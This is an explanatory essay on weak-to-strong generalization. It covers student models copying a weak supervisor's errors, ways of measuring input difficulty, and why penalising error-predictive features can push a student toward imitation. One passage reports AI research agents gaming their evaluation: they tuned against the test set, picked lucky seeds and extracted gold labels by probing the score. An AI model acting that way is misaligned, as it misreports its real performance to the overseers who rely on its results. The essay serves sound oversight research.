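# When a weak supervisor's errors fall on hard inputs: the limit this sets on debiasing students

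## What does it mean to debias a student trained by a weaker supervisor?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable machine-learning model to outperform the less capable model whose labels it trained on. It matters to AI safety because people steer today's language models largely by rating their outputs, and raters will make mistakes once the outputs become too complex for them to check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of intricate code, which people could not reliably judge for safety or for whether it follows the user's intentions. To study the problem before such assistants exist, the researchers used a small language model in place of the human rater and a large one in place of the assistant.

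The small model is the weak supervisor and the large model is the student. An input's gold label is its correct answer. A supervisor error, written E = 1, is an input on which the supervisor's label differs from the gold label. A student trained on the supervisor's labels may learn these errors along with the task. Debiasing the student means changing its training so that it learns the task without the errors.

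### Three models and one score

The experiment starts with a small and a large language model, both already pretrained, meaning that they have learned from a large body of text. Researchers fine-tune the small model, training it further on one narrower task with gold labels. The small model then labels new inputs, and the researchers fine-tune the student, a copy of the large model, on these labels alone, including the wrong ones. Finally, they fine-tune a second copy of the large model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do without labelling errors.

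Burns and colleagues condense the three accuracies into a single score, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 70% of test questions correctly, the ceiling model 90% and the student 80%. The student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. Because PGR is an average over the whole test set, it doesn't show which questions the student improved on. All 10 points could come from easy questions that the supervisor got wrong, while the student did no better than the supervisor on the hard ones.

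The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even under very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Students recovered close to none of the gap under the smallest supervisors, and for a given supervisor, larger students recovered less. On reward modelling, where a model predicts which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. Of the three settings, reward modelling is the closest to how developers steer chatbots.

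### The truth, or a model of the supervisor

A student can fit its training labels by working out the correct answer or by working out what the supervisor would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difference with an imagined security system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the cameras will show. The system's builders add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and train it on scenes simple enough for people to label. Two different reporters would do well in this training. The "direct translator" converts the system's own information about the room into an answer. The "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from the video. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows it, the direct translator answers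 no and the human simulator answers yes.

The two reporters have the same training loss on scenes that people label correctly, so minimising the loss on those scenes doesn't favour either one. If people mislabel even one scene, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake. Imitation in the weak-to-strong setting is the same behaviour, with a small model that makes many mistakes in place of the human.

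The loss favours a student that copies the supervisor's errors. With the 70% supervisor, on a task with two possible answers, a student that predicts the supervisor perfectly matches every training label, so its loss can go to zero. A student that always finds the truth contradicts 30% of its labels. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. If the truthful student can't tell where the supervisor is wrong, the best it can do is put 70% on the true answer every time, for an average loss of 0.61. Putting 50% on each answer gives 0.69. Only a student that can predict the supervisor's errors can get below 0.61, so training pushes the student towards any feature that helps it predict them.

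Burns and colleagues conclude that, with unlimited weak labels, plain fitting should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Newer methods still create an incentive to imitate. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that students in recent work on reasoning still train to match outputs that the weak model defines, so the optimum of the objective is the weak model itself or a target derived from it.

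Students beat their supervisors anyway, and the usual explanation is pretraining. A forum post with the same title as the OpenAI paper, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), compares the student to a reader of a textbook full of typos. Because the reader considers only grammatical sentences and most typos are ungrammatical, the reader learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. A pretrained student likewise cannot easily reproduce the supervisor's mistakes without also making errors on similar inputs that the supervisor got right. According to the post, the student should at some point learn the mistakes too, as the gap in ability widens and weak labels accumulate.

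### Signs of copying in 2023

Burns and colleagues first looked for imitation by measuring the agreement rate, the share of test inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer. A student that knew every correct answer would agree with a 70% supervisor on exactly 70% of inputs. After plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, on all three kinds of task and at every model size. The excess means that student and supervisor share some wrong answers, but they could do so without any copying. Suppose a model trained on gold labels reached 90% accuracy on a two-answer task, and all its mistakes fell on questions that the 70% supervisor also missed. It would agree with the supervisor 80% of the time without having seen any of the supervisor's labels.

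The course of training is better evidence. When the gap in ability was large, the student's accuracy against gold labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before the student had seen every training example once. Memorising individual examples cannot explain such an early decline. The student was learning patterns in the supervisor's labels that the gold labels do not share. To measure the damage, the researchers stopped training when gold accuracy peaked, which requires gold labels. This raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling. Those figures may be slightly too high, since the peak of a noisy curve is partly luck. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers reduced both its copying of the supervisor and the decline in accuracy on the language tasks.

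Theoretical work has since reproduced the pattern in simple models. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a form of linear regression on random features and finds one regime in which the student beats its teacher only while the number of weak labels stays within a bounded range. In a second regime, where the student has enough features, more weak labels help. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that the student in a related model can reach the best possible rate of improvement even though the teacher's own error does not shrink with more data. Whether more weak labels eventually do harm therefore depends on the student as well as on the labels.

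In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to fit them. This runs against the argument from the loss. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least on limited data. They also warn that this may make their results too optimistic, because their students had no special experience of predicting weak models, whereas a future model that has read a great deal of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a human rater would say.

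### The best results so far

Weak-to-strong scores have risen since then, and the best ones need careful reading. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) came close to gold-label training by discarding doubtful labels. They used a dataset with gold labels to train a small network to estimate, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether a given label was correct. For the knowledge and mathematics tasks, the network then scored weak labels on other datasets of the same format. The student trained only on the labels with the highest scores. On multiple-choice questions, it was statistically indistinguishable from a student trained on the same number of gold labels in five of eight model pairings, and better in one. On competition mathematics, students recovered over 90% of the benefit of gold labels from a supervisor that solved fewer than 5% of the test problems.

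Recovery in that study differs from PGR because it starts from the student's accuracy before fine-tuning, not the supervisor's accuracy. The table gives average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks for a 14-billion-parameter student and a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor, both from the Qwen family of open models. The PGR column is calculated from these accuracies, using the supervisor's accuracy before any fine-tuning.

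| Model | Accuracy | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 52.6% | 0 | – |
| Student before fine-tuning | 79.4% | 0.78 | 0% |
| Student on unfiltered weak labels | 86.0% | 0.97 | 87% |
| Student on filtered weak labels | 87.1% | 1.00 | 101% |
| Student on gold labels | 87.0% | 1 | 100% |

Over three quarters of the gap had closed before the student saw any weak label, so a PGR near 1 on such benchmarks can be mostly due to pretraining. The filter also needs gold labels from a neighbouring dataset, and on chess it favoured the easier puzzles.

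AI agents reached a much higher PGR than published methods on one testbed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 work on the problem. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

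The figure probably overstates what the methods can do. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune against the test set. Some selected lucky random seeds, and some extracted gold labels by flipping one prediction at a time and checking the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an announcement of the same study, states that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup. On data from other domains, which gave a fairer test, the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding (about double the human baseline). The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse.

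Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' debiasing ideas, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task, on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. It gained half a percentage point, which is within the noise. The method estimates from several features of each input how often the supervisor mislabels inputs of that kind, then combines the supervisor's label with the large model's own prior opinion, relying on the prior where the supervisor looks unreliable. This helps little unless the prior is better than the supervisor's label on those inputs, and in the production trial the prior, a forced choice between reply A and reply B, was too weak to correct many labels.

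### An unknown bias and no gold labels

Most debiasing research deals with an easier case. For example, a classifier trained to recognise boats from photographs in which nearly every boat is on water may rely on the water, which predicts the label but isn't what makes something a boat. A developer who knows about this cue can give more weight to photographs of boats on trailers, or penalise the classifier for encoding information about water.

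In the weak-to-strong setting, the unwanted cue is whatever makes the supervisor's mistakes predictable. Burns and colleagues describe their problem as a particularly difficult form of debiasing because nobody knows in advance what that cue is. The mistakes also depend on the input, unlike random label noise, which tends to cancel out over many examples. Some methods search for unknown biases, for instance by retraining on the examples where a model's loss is highest. With weak labels, though, a high loss only shows that the student and supervisor disagree on that input. If the student was right, extra training on it teaches the student the supervisor's error.

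Gold labels would settle such disagreements, and unlabelled data cannot always replace them. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for linear students trained with squared error. Such a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two supervisors have the same average error of 5, yet the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. They also construct two worlds with identical inputs, supervisor predictions and trained students, but different true answers. In the first world, a student trained on one particular supervisor has an error one unit higher than that supervisor's, while in the second its error is three units lower. A developer cannot determine which world is real from any amount of unlabelled data, but can do so with a limited number of gold labels. The proof does not cover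 the fine-tuning of large language models, which is not linear, but it rules out any general method for detecting inherited errors from predictions alone.

A developer without gold labels might therefore penalise every error-predictive feature, meaning anything in the input or in the student's internal representation that helps to predict the supervisor's errors (E = 1). But supervisors tend to err on hard inputs, which are those that a model or person of their level is likely to get wrong. The features that predict these errors may then overlap with the features the student needs to solve those inputs. We call this overlap entanglement. The question is how much accuracy on hard inputs a student loses when training suppresses error-predictive features, and whether another intervention can keep it from imitating the supervisor's errors without that loss.

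## Do supervisors really err mostly on hard inputs?

Entanglement is a serious problem only if supervisors' errors fall mainly on hard inputs. Burns and colleagues treat this as plausible, calling weak labels that are good on easy examples and poor on hard ones a natural type of systematic error, but they did not measure how common it is. That requires a measure of difficulty that is independent of the supervisor's errors, and some of the usual measures depend on them.

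### How researchers measure difficulty

For language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained models of several sizes on gold labels. They defined an input's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that, like every larger model, gets it right. For example, if the second-smallest of four models fails on a question and the other three answer it correctly, the question's difficulty is the size of the third-smallest model.

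The website Lichess rates the difficulty of chess puzzles by treating each attempt as a game between the puzzle and the player. Both have an Elo rating, which rises after a win and falls after a loss, so a puzzle that defeats strong players ends up with a high rating. In the OpenAI experiments, puzzle ratings went as low as 695, and puzzles rated above 2000 counted as hard. The rating reflects how people do on the whole sequence of moves, whereas the models only had to predict the first one. A puzzle that people find easy can also be hard for a model, and vice versa.

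Most datasets have no such score, so the researchers also had GPT-4 pick the easier question in random pairs and converted its choices into Elo scores. On reasoning tasks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems with human difficulty levels from 1 to 5, the scores agreed fairly well with the human levels and with a weak model's confidence. On some language tasks the measures agreed poorly. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, but a long question may be easy for a small model because it provides more context.

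The supervisor's own confidence is the easiest measure of difficulty to obtain. A classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a probability near 50% on a two-answer question suggests that the question is hard for it. Burns and colleagues found that their weak supervisors were typically well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence were correct.

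### Confidence as a sign of difficulty

A model's confidence does not necessarily reflect whether other models find a problem hard. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* by giving eight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, 500 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, HARP and E2H-AMC. For each model, they measured a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong.

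They then compared these scores with several signs of low confidence. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The last two columns combine both benchmarks. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Sign of low confidence | E2H-AMC | HARP | Problems the model solved | Problems the model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers change when the problem is reworded | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
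| Repeated attempts give different answers | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| The solution is long | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| The model is unsure of each next token | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Unstable answers and long solutions are moderately good signs of difficulty, but token probabilities are poor ones. Instability under rewording also correlated with difficulty in reading comprehension, deduction and general knowledge, at between 0.24 and 0.48.

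The last column matters most for weak-to-strong training, where the inputs of interest are the ones the supervisor gets wrong. On problems that a model failed, all four signs were weak predictors of whether other models failed too. A developer who finds a supervisor error therefore can't use the supervisor's confidence to tell whether the input was hard or the supervisor made a mistake on an easy one.

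Models do sometimes slip on problems they can solve. One HARP problem states that √(x + 2) = 2 and asks for (x + 2)². Of the eight models, only Qwen3-8B got it wrong. When the researchers reworded the problem in seven ways, Qwen3-8B answered every version correctly, so by this measure it had no difficulty with the problem.

### Measures that make the claim true by definition

If a developer defines a hard input as one that the supervisor gets wrong, every supervisor error falls on a hard input by definition. The claim that supervisors err on hard inputs is then true however the supervisor behaves, so it gives no information about actual supervisors.

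The smallest-model measure has the same flaw if the supervisor is one of the models on the scale. It sets a question's difficulty at the size of the smallest model that answers correctly and above which every larger model does too, so any question the supervisor fails is rated as too hard for it. Even a slip on the square-root problem would count as an error on a hard input. Confidence is not circular in this way, because a developer can compute it without knowing which answers are wrong. But a calibrated supervisor by definition errs more often where its confidence is low, so the correlation doesn't show that the inputs would be hard for anyone else.

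Human ratings are independent of a model's errors, so chess Elo and the levels in MATH avoid the circularity when the supervisor is a model. Chess Elo does not avoid it when the supervisor is a person, because puzzles get high ratings when people fail them. Rankings by a separate language model are also independent, but they can reflect something other than difficulty, as GPT-4's rankings reflected length.

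Leaving the supervisor out of the group of models that defines difficulty, as Bao and colleagues did, also works, but the result then depends on which models are in the group. When they split their eight models into two groups of four, in all 35 possible ways, the median correlation between the groups' difficulty scores was 0.82 on E2H-AMC but only 0.46 on HARP.

### Evidence that errors concentrate

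Models err more on problems that people consider hard. Bao and colleagues compared the share of the eight models that failed each problem with the benchmarks' human difficulty levels, and found correlations of 0.54 on E2H-AMC and 0.35 on HARP. These correlations are moderate, so many of the models' errors must fall on problems that people would rate as easy.

The same study sorted 200 problems from E2H-AMC, and 200 from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, into four difficulty bands. Two of the smaller models, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4-14B, averaged exactly 0% accuracy in the hardest band and 100% in the easiest. These scores suggest that the bands depend on the models' own answers, which would make this comparison circular. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 provides a fairer test because it was not one of the study's reference models. The table shows its errors, calculated from its accuracy in each band.

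| Band | E2H-AMC problems | GPT-5.4 errors | MMLU problems | GPT-5.4 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 33 | 22 | 15 | 8 |
| Hard | 35 | 11 | 15 | 2 |
| Easy | 37 | 3 | 49 | 4 |
| Easiest | 95 | 6 | 121 | 2 |

On E2H-AMC, the two harder bands contain a third of the problems and nearly 80% of the errors. On MMLU, they contain 15% of the problems and 10 of the 16 errors. So errors concentrate on problems that other models find hard, but between a fifth and two fifths of the errors fall in the easier bands. GPT-5.4 is much more capable than the usual weak supervisor, and a weaker model would probably make more errors there too.

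For human annotators, the case rests more on assumption. Researchers who study noisy labels often generate the noise themselves. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) describes one method that makes a wrong label more likely the closer an input lies to the boundary between two classes. This method assumes that people err on hard inputs, so it can't be evidence that they do. To obtain real mistakes, the paper uses labels from paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images.

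Work on images gives some indirect support. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) creates label noise by degrading images to a controlled degree, then compares the resulting spread of labels with CIFAR10-H, a record of how people's labels for the same kind of image vary. This noise was closer to the human pattern than a rival method's noise, and its advantage grew as the noise rate rose. Mild degradation generally gave the closest match. This fits the idea that people's labels become unreliable when an image is hard to make out. But disagreement between people isn't the same as error, and naming the object in a picture is very different from judging a million lines of code.

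### Easy inputs that mislead

People can also be wrong about easy inputs, for example because they prefer longer answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports, in a review of earlier work, that language models acting as judges favour wordy texts and answers in certain positions, and that human annotators sometimes have the same biases. Suppose a user asks a simple factual question and gets a correct reply of two lines and a wrong one of four paragraphs. A rater who prefers the longer reply makes an error on an easy input. Polished writing or flattery could mislead a rater in the same way.

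If all supervisor errors were like this, penalising the misleading feature would do the student little harm, because a reply's length isn't what makes it correct. But in the mathematics experiments above, the length of a model's solution was one of the best signs that a problem was hard, so a student trained to ignore or avoid length might do worse on those problems.

Multiple-choice tests help separate hard questions from misleading ones. If models don't know the answer and guess, their answers should be spread over the wrong options. If one wrong option is tempting, most of them should choose it.

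When two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on one run by Hugging Face. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42% against 13%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their developers and architectures differed.

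Some questions mislead nearly every model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on more than 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong option. Instead, all 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did so on each of six others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

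These results cast doubt on the measure of difficulty that excludes the supervisor. A question with one tempting wrong option looks hard because most models fail it, but a model may need no special ability to avoid that option. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that this similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions. They conclude that difficulty explains little of the trend.

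### Shared mistakes are not proof of imitation

Shared mistakes also make imitation hard to measure. In an online discussion of the 2023 results, one participant estimated from the published charts how much of the student's error came from copying the supervisor. The estimate takes a supervisor with 60% accuracy on language tasks and splits the student's errors into two parts:

- Where the supervisor is right, the student agrees with it about 90% of the time. The student is therefore wrong on its own account on 10% of 60%, or 6% of all inputs.
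- Where the supervisor is wrong, a student of middling size agrees with it about 70% of the time. The student therefore repeats the supervisor's error on 70% of 40%, or 28% of all inputs.

The student is wrong on 34% of inputs, and 28 of those 34 percentage points look like errors copied from the supervisor. If they are, learning the supervisor's errors is the main limit on the student's accuracy.

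Another participant objected that the estimate counts every shared error as a copied one. That count is correct only if the student would have answered all those inputs correctly without weak labels. But, as with the agreement rates above, a gold-trained student can also share errors with the supervisor. Some inputs are hard for both models, and the models share traits that could lead to the same mistakes. If they are the same size, nearly all their errors will coincide.

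The objection implies a control. Researchers should train another copy of the student on gold labels, and count only the agreement that this copy does not show:

excess agreement = P(student agrees with supervisor | E = 1) − P(gold-trained copy agrees with supervisor | E = 1)

Suppose the gold-trained copy agrees with the supervisor on 40% of the supervisor's errors. The excess is then 70 − 40 = 30 points. Since the supervisor errs on 40% of inputs, copying accounts for 30% of those errors, or 12% of all inputs, not 28%. Burns and colleagues' charts of agreement with supervisor errors do not include a gold-trained copy. Without one, it's unclear why their larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often. They may resist copying, or they may be better at the task and make fewer errors of their own.

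Goel and colleagues ran something close to this control. They used 12 pairs of models, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the OpenAI paper's two-answer language tasks. For each pair, they sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and a gold-trained copy of the student were each right. On questions where only the gold-trained copy was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time and repeated the supervisor's error the other 28.1%.

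On average, the supervisor scored 79.2% and the gold-trained copy 86.3%. The researchers give 89.2% as the ceiling for a student that could combine what both models know. If this is the share of questions that at least one of them got right, both were wrong on 10.8%. The supervisor was wrong on 20.8%, so by this rough calculation the gold-trained copy was also wrong on about half of the questions the supervisor got wrong, without having seen any weak labels.

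That leaves 10% of questions on which the supervisor was wrong and the gold-trained copy was right. The student repeated the supervisor's error on 28.1% of these, or 2.8% of all questions. The student was wrong on 17.5% of all questions, so these repeated errors make up about a sixth of its total. The estimate from the online discussion was more than four fifths.

The two figures come from different experiments, and some of the gap between them is real. Goel and colleagues trained their students with the confidence loss, which reduces copying, and used supervisors that were more accurate and closer in size to the students. Plain fine-tuning under a much weaker supervisor would probably cause more copying. But two copies of a model trained on the same gold labels usually disagree on some questions, so part of the 2.8% would have occurred anyway.

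The student also gained from following its supervisor. On questions where the gold-trained copy was wrong and the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. These questions are about 3% of the total, so the gain is a little over one percentage point. A method that prevents any copying of the supervisor would lose these correct answers along with the copied errors.

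## Why can suppressing predictors of error remove what hard inputs require?

Four variables help explain how penalizing features that predict the supervisor's errors can reduce a student's accuracy on hard inputs. Y is the true answer and S is the supervisor's label. As before, E is 1 when the supervisor is wrong and 0 otherwise. D is 1 for a hard input and 0 for an easy one.

### The penalty

A neural network computes its answer in layers, and each layer turns the input into a list of numbers called a representation, written Z. To penalise error-predictive features, the developer trains a second network, the adversary, to predict E from Z. The adversary needs examples of E, so the developer must have gold labels for at least a sample of inputs. The student trains to fit the supervisor's labels and, at the same time, to make the adversary's predictions as poor as possible. With enough data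 and flexible networks, this amounts to minimising

H(S | Z) + λ · I(Z; E)

H(S | Z) is the uncertainty about the supervisor's label S that remains once Z is known. It equals the lowest average loss any network could achieve when predicting S from Z. The mutual information I(Z; E) is how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about E. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both H(S | Z) and I(Z; E) are measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, which equals 0.69 on the scale of the losses quoted earlier.

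*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of training in general. The goal is a representation that keeps information about a target and drops information about an attribute, such as a person's ethnicity. Ideally it would keep all the information about the target and none about the attribute, but such a representation may not exist if the two depend on each other. In the weak-to-strong setting, the attribute is E and the target is S. But the developer cares about a third quantity, Y, which is not in the objective.

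### A worked example

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 short programs as correct or buggy, and it mislabels 5% of the 700 easy programs and 40% of the 300 hard ones. The derivations from this invented example are original except for steps that use a published theorem.

The student can judge a program by a shallow rule, which checks for familiar signs of a bug, or by a careful rule, which traces what the program does. The tracing goes wrong one time in ten, even on easy programs. The supervisor can use only the shallow rule, so S is the shallow rule's answer. Half the programs at each difficulty level are buggy, and each rule misses a bug as often as it reports one that isn't there.

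| | Easy (700) | Hard (300) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor errors | 35 | 120 | 155 |
| Shallow rule right | 665 | 180 | 845 |
| Careful rule right | 630 | 270 | 900 |
| Shallow rule on easy, careful rule on hard | 665 | 270 | 935 |

The supervisor is 84.5% accurate, and 77% of its errors fall on hard programs. The uncertainty about whether it errs (E) is 0.62 bits. Knowing a program's difficulty (D) reduces this to 0.49, so D carries about 0.13 bits of information about E, a fifth of the total. Using D would lower an adversary's loss, because the chance of an error rises from 5% on easy programs to 40% on hard ones. It would not improve the adversary's accuracy, because the supervisor is still right on 60% of hard programs, which makes "no error" the best guess at both levels of difficulty.

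The student's accuracy depends on which features remain after suppression. The figures below are the best accuracies achievable from the student's representation using gold labels. Training on weak labels may give lower accuracy.

With both rules and D, the student scores 93.5%. When the two rules disagree, exactly one is right. The shallow rule is right more often on easy programs and the careful rule more often on hard ones, so the student picks its rule by difficulty.

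If the penalty erases D, the student has to treat all disagreements between the careful rule and the shallow rule alike. Over all 1,000 programs, the careful rule is right on 55 more programs than the shallow rule, so the student does best by always following it, which gives 90% accuracy. The 35 answers lost are all on easy programs, and accuracy on hard programs stays at 90%.

If the penalty also erases the features the careful rule depends on, only the shallow rule is left. The student then scores 84.5%, the same as its supervisor, and its accuracy on hard programs falls from 90% to 60%.

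A penalty on predictors of error could remove the careful rule because the features that rule uses may show that a program is hard. One such feature is the number of steps in the trace, just as solution length was one of the better signs of difficulty in the mathematics experiments of Bao and colleagues. But the careful rule's answer also predicts errors, even if the student keeps no trace of the steps.

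Suppose the two rules make mistakes independently at each level of difficulty. They then disagree on about 224 programs. The supervisor is wrong on about 140 of these, but on only about 16 of the 776 programs where the rules agree. Whether the rules agree therefore carries 0.30 bits about E, more than twice as much as D does. A penalty that erased only difficulty would leave the adversary with most of its information. To satisfy the penalty completely, the student must drop one of the two answers.

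### Truth and label together reveal the error

The same problem arises for a student that knows the truth. For two classes coded as 0 and 1, E is the exclusive-or of Y and S, an operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

E = Y xor S

Any two of the truth, the supervisor's label, and the supervisor's error determine the third. So a representation that reveals both the truth and the supervisor's label also reveals every supervisor error.

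Suppose the student fits the supervisor's labels perfectly, so that S can be read from Z, and the penalty succeeds completely, so that Z contains no information about E. Then whatever value Z takes, the supervisor has a 15.5% chance of being wrong, and S is the true answer with probability 84.5%. The best guess is therefore always S, so the student has exactly the supervisor's accuracy and its performance gap recovered is 0.

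This argument holds for any pattern of errors that the student can reproduce, whether or not the errors fall on hard inputs, and for a student of any ability. It also extends to tasks with more than two answers, as long as the supervisor is right more than half the time. A worse supervisor imposes a looser limit. If the supervisor solves 5% of problems, a student can answer up to 95% of all problems correctly while its representation reveals S and nothing about E, because an adversary that always guesses "error" is already right 95% of the time.

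In practice neither the fit nor the penalty is perfect. Because Y and S determine E, the uncertainty about E can't be greater than the uncertainty about Y and the uncertainty about S added together. This gives

H(Y | Z) + H(S | Z) ≥ H(E) − I(Z; E)

In the example, H(E) is 0.62 bits. If the penalty drives I(Z; E) to zero, at least 0.62 bits of uncertainty must remain about the truth and the supervisor's label combined. The training loss pushes H(S | Z) towards zero, but nothing in the objective pushes H(Y | Z) down, because the student trains without gold labels. The student therefore loses information about the truth.

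A student that represents only S has zero loss on the weak labels and zero penalty, so no other student can do better, whatever the value of λ. A student that represents only Y also has zero penalty, because buggy and correct programs are equally likely to mislead the supervisor, but its loss is 0.62 bits. A student that represents both Y and S fits the labels perfectly but has a penalty of 0.62λ.

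Without the penalty, the student that represents both would tie with the pure imitator, because it would also give the supervisor's answers. A developer could still recover the truth from that student's representation, but the penalty breaks the tie in favour of the imitator.

Burns and colleagues found signs that real students' representations hold more of the truth than their answers do. They trained linear classifiers with gold labels on the final layer of large models. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation with a threshold. On a model that had seen no task labels, these classifiers averaged 72% on a subset of the language tasks. After fine-tuning on weak labels they averaged 78%, noticeably better than the fine-tuned student's own answers. Fine-tuning on gold labels gave 82%. So fine-tuning on weak labels had made the truth easier to read from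 the representation. A penalty on E during fine-tuning would work against that improvement, at least if the representation also held the supervisor's label.

These results concern the best possible solution, which real training may not reach. Burns and colleagues found that large pretrained students had trouble reproducing their supervisors' errors. While H(S | Z) stays above zero, the representation can hold some information about the truth, but it can hold less as students get better at predicting their supervisors.

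### What the adversary can see

How much a penalty harms the student also depends on what information the developer gives the adversary. The table shows how many bits about E each adversary could get from the student in the example, for several possible contents of the student's representation. The adversary in the last column sees only the representation and can use only a linear classifier.

| Representation contains | Loss in fitting S | Adversary sees Z | Adversary sees Z and S | Linear adversary sees Z |
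|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's label S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth Y | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Y and S | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Careful rule's answer | 0.77 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Careful rule's answer and S | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Difficulty D | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Suppose the developer penalises the student's answers instead of its internal layers, and the adversary sees each answer together with the supervisor's label, S. Including S seems an obvious way to help the adversary predict supervisor errors, because S is available for every training input. If the student always answers truthfully, the adversary can find every supervisor error by checking where the student's answer differs from S. If the student always imitates the supervisor, the two never differ and the adversary learns nothing about the errors. The penalty is therefore highest for the truthful student and zero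 for the imitator, which is the reverse of what the developer wanted.

It also applies to the 93.5% student. That student differs from its supervisor on about 126 programs, all of them hard, and is right on about 108 of them. These corrections give the adversary what it needs to predict the supervisor's errors.

If the adversary is given the answers without S, the penalty neither harms nor helps in this example. A truthful answer, the careful rule's answer and the supervisor's own label all carry zero bits about E, so the penalty is the same for the imitator as for the truthful student.

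The choice of layer matters for similar reasons. The 93.5% student needs D only to choose between its two rules. After that, it can discard everything except its final answer, which carries no information about E. A penalty on a layer after the choice need not reduce accuracy, provided that the layer doesn't also hold S. The same penalty on a layer before the choice erases D while the student still needs it, and accuracy drops to 90%.

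### Linear penalties

Guarding against a weaker adversary, such as a linear classifier, removes less information from the representation. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing a concept from a representation, proves that no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess if and only if the representation has the same average for every value of the label. If the averages are the same, any linear classifier gives every group the same average score. For the usual losses, replacing each group's scores with their average never raises the loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier. Conversely, if a constant is the best linear predictor, the averages must be equal.

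In the example, the two classes are coded as +1 and −1, and Y and S are two of the numbers in the representation. When the supervisor is right, the pair (Y, S) is (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), equally often. When it is wrong, the pair is (+1, −1) or (−1, +1), again equally often. The average is (0, 0) in both cases, so a linear adversary learns nothing about E from Y and S, although together they determine E.

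Unlike Y and S, difficulty (D) predicts the supervisor's errors. Hard programs make up 77% of those the supervisor mislabels, but only 21% of those it labels correctly. A linear penalty therefore erases D and leaves Y and S intact. This result depends on the classes being balanced and the errors being symmetric at each level of difficulty.

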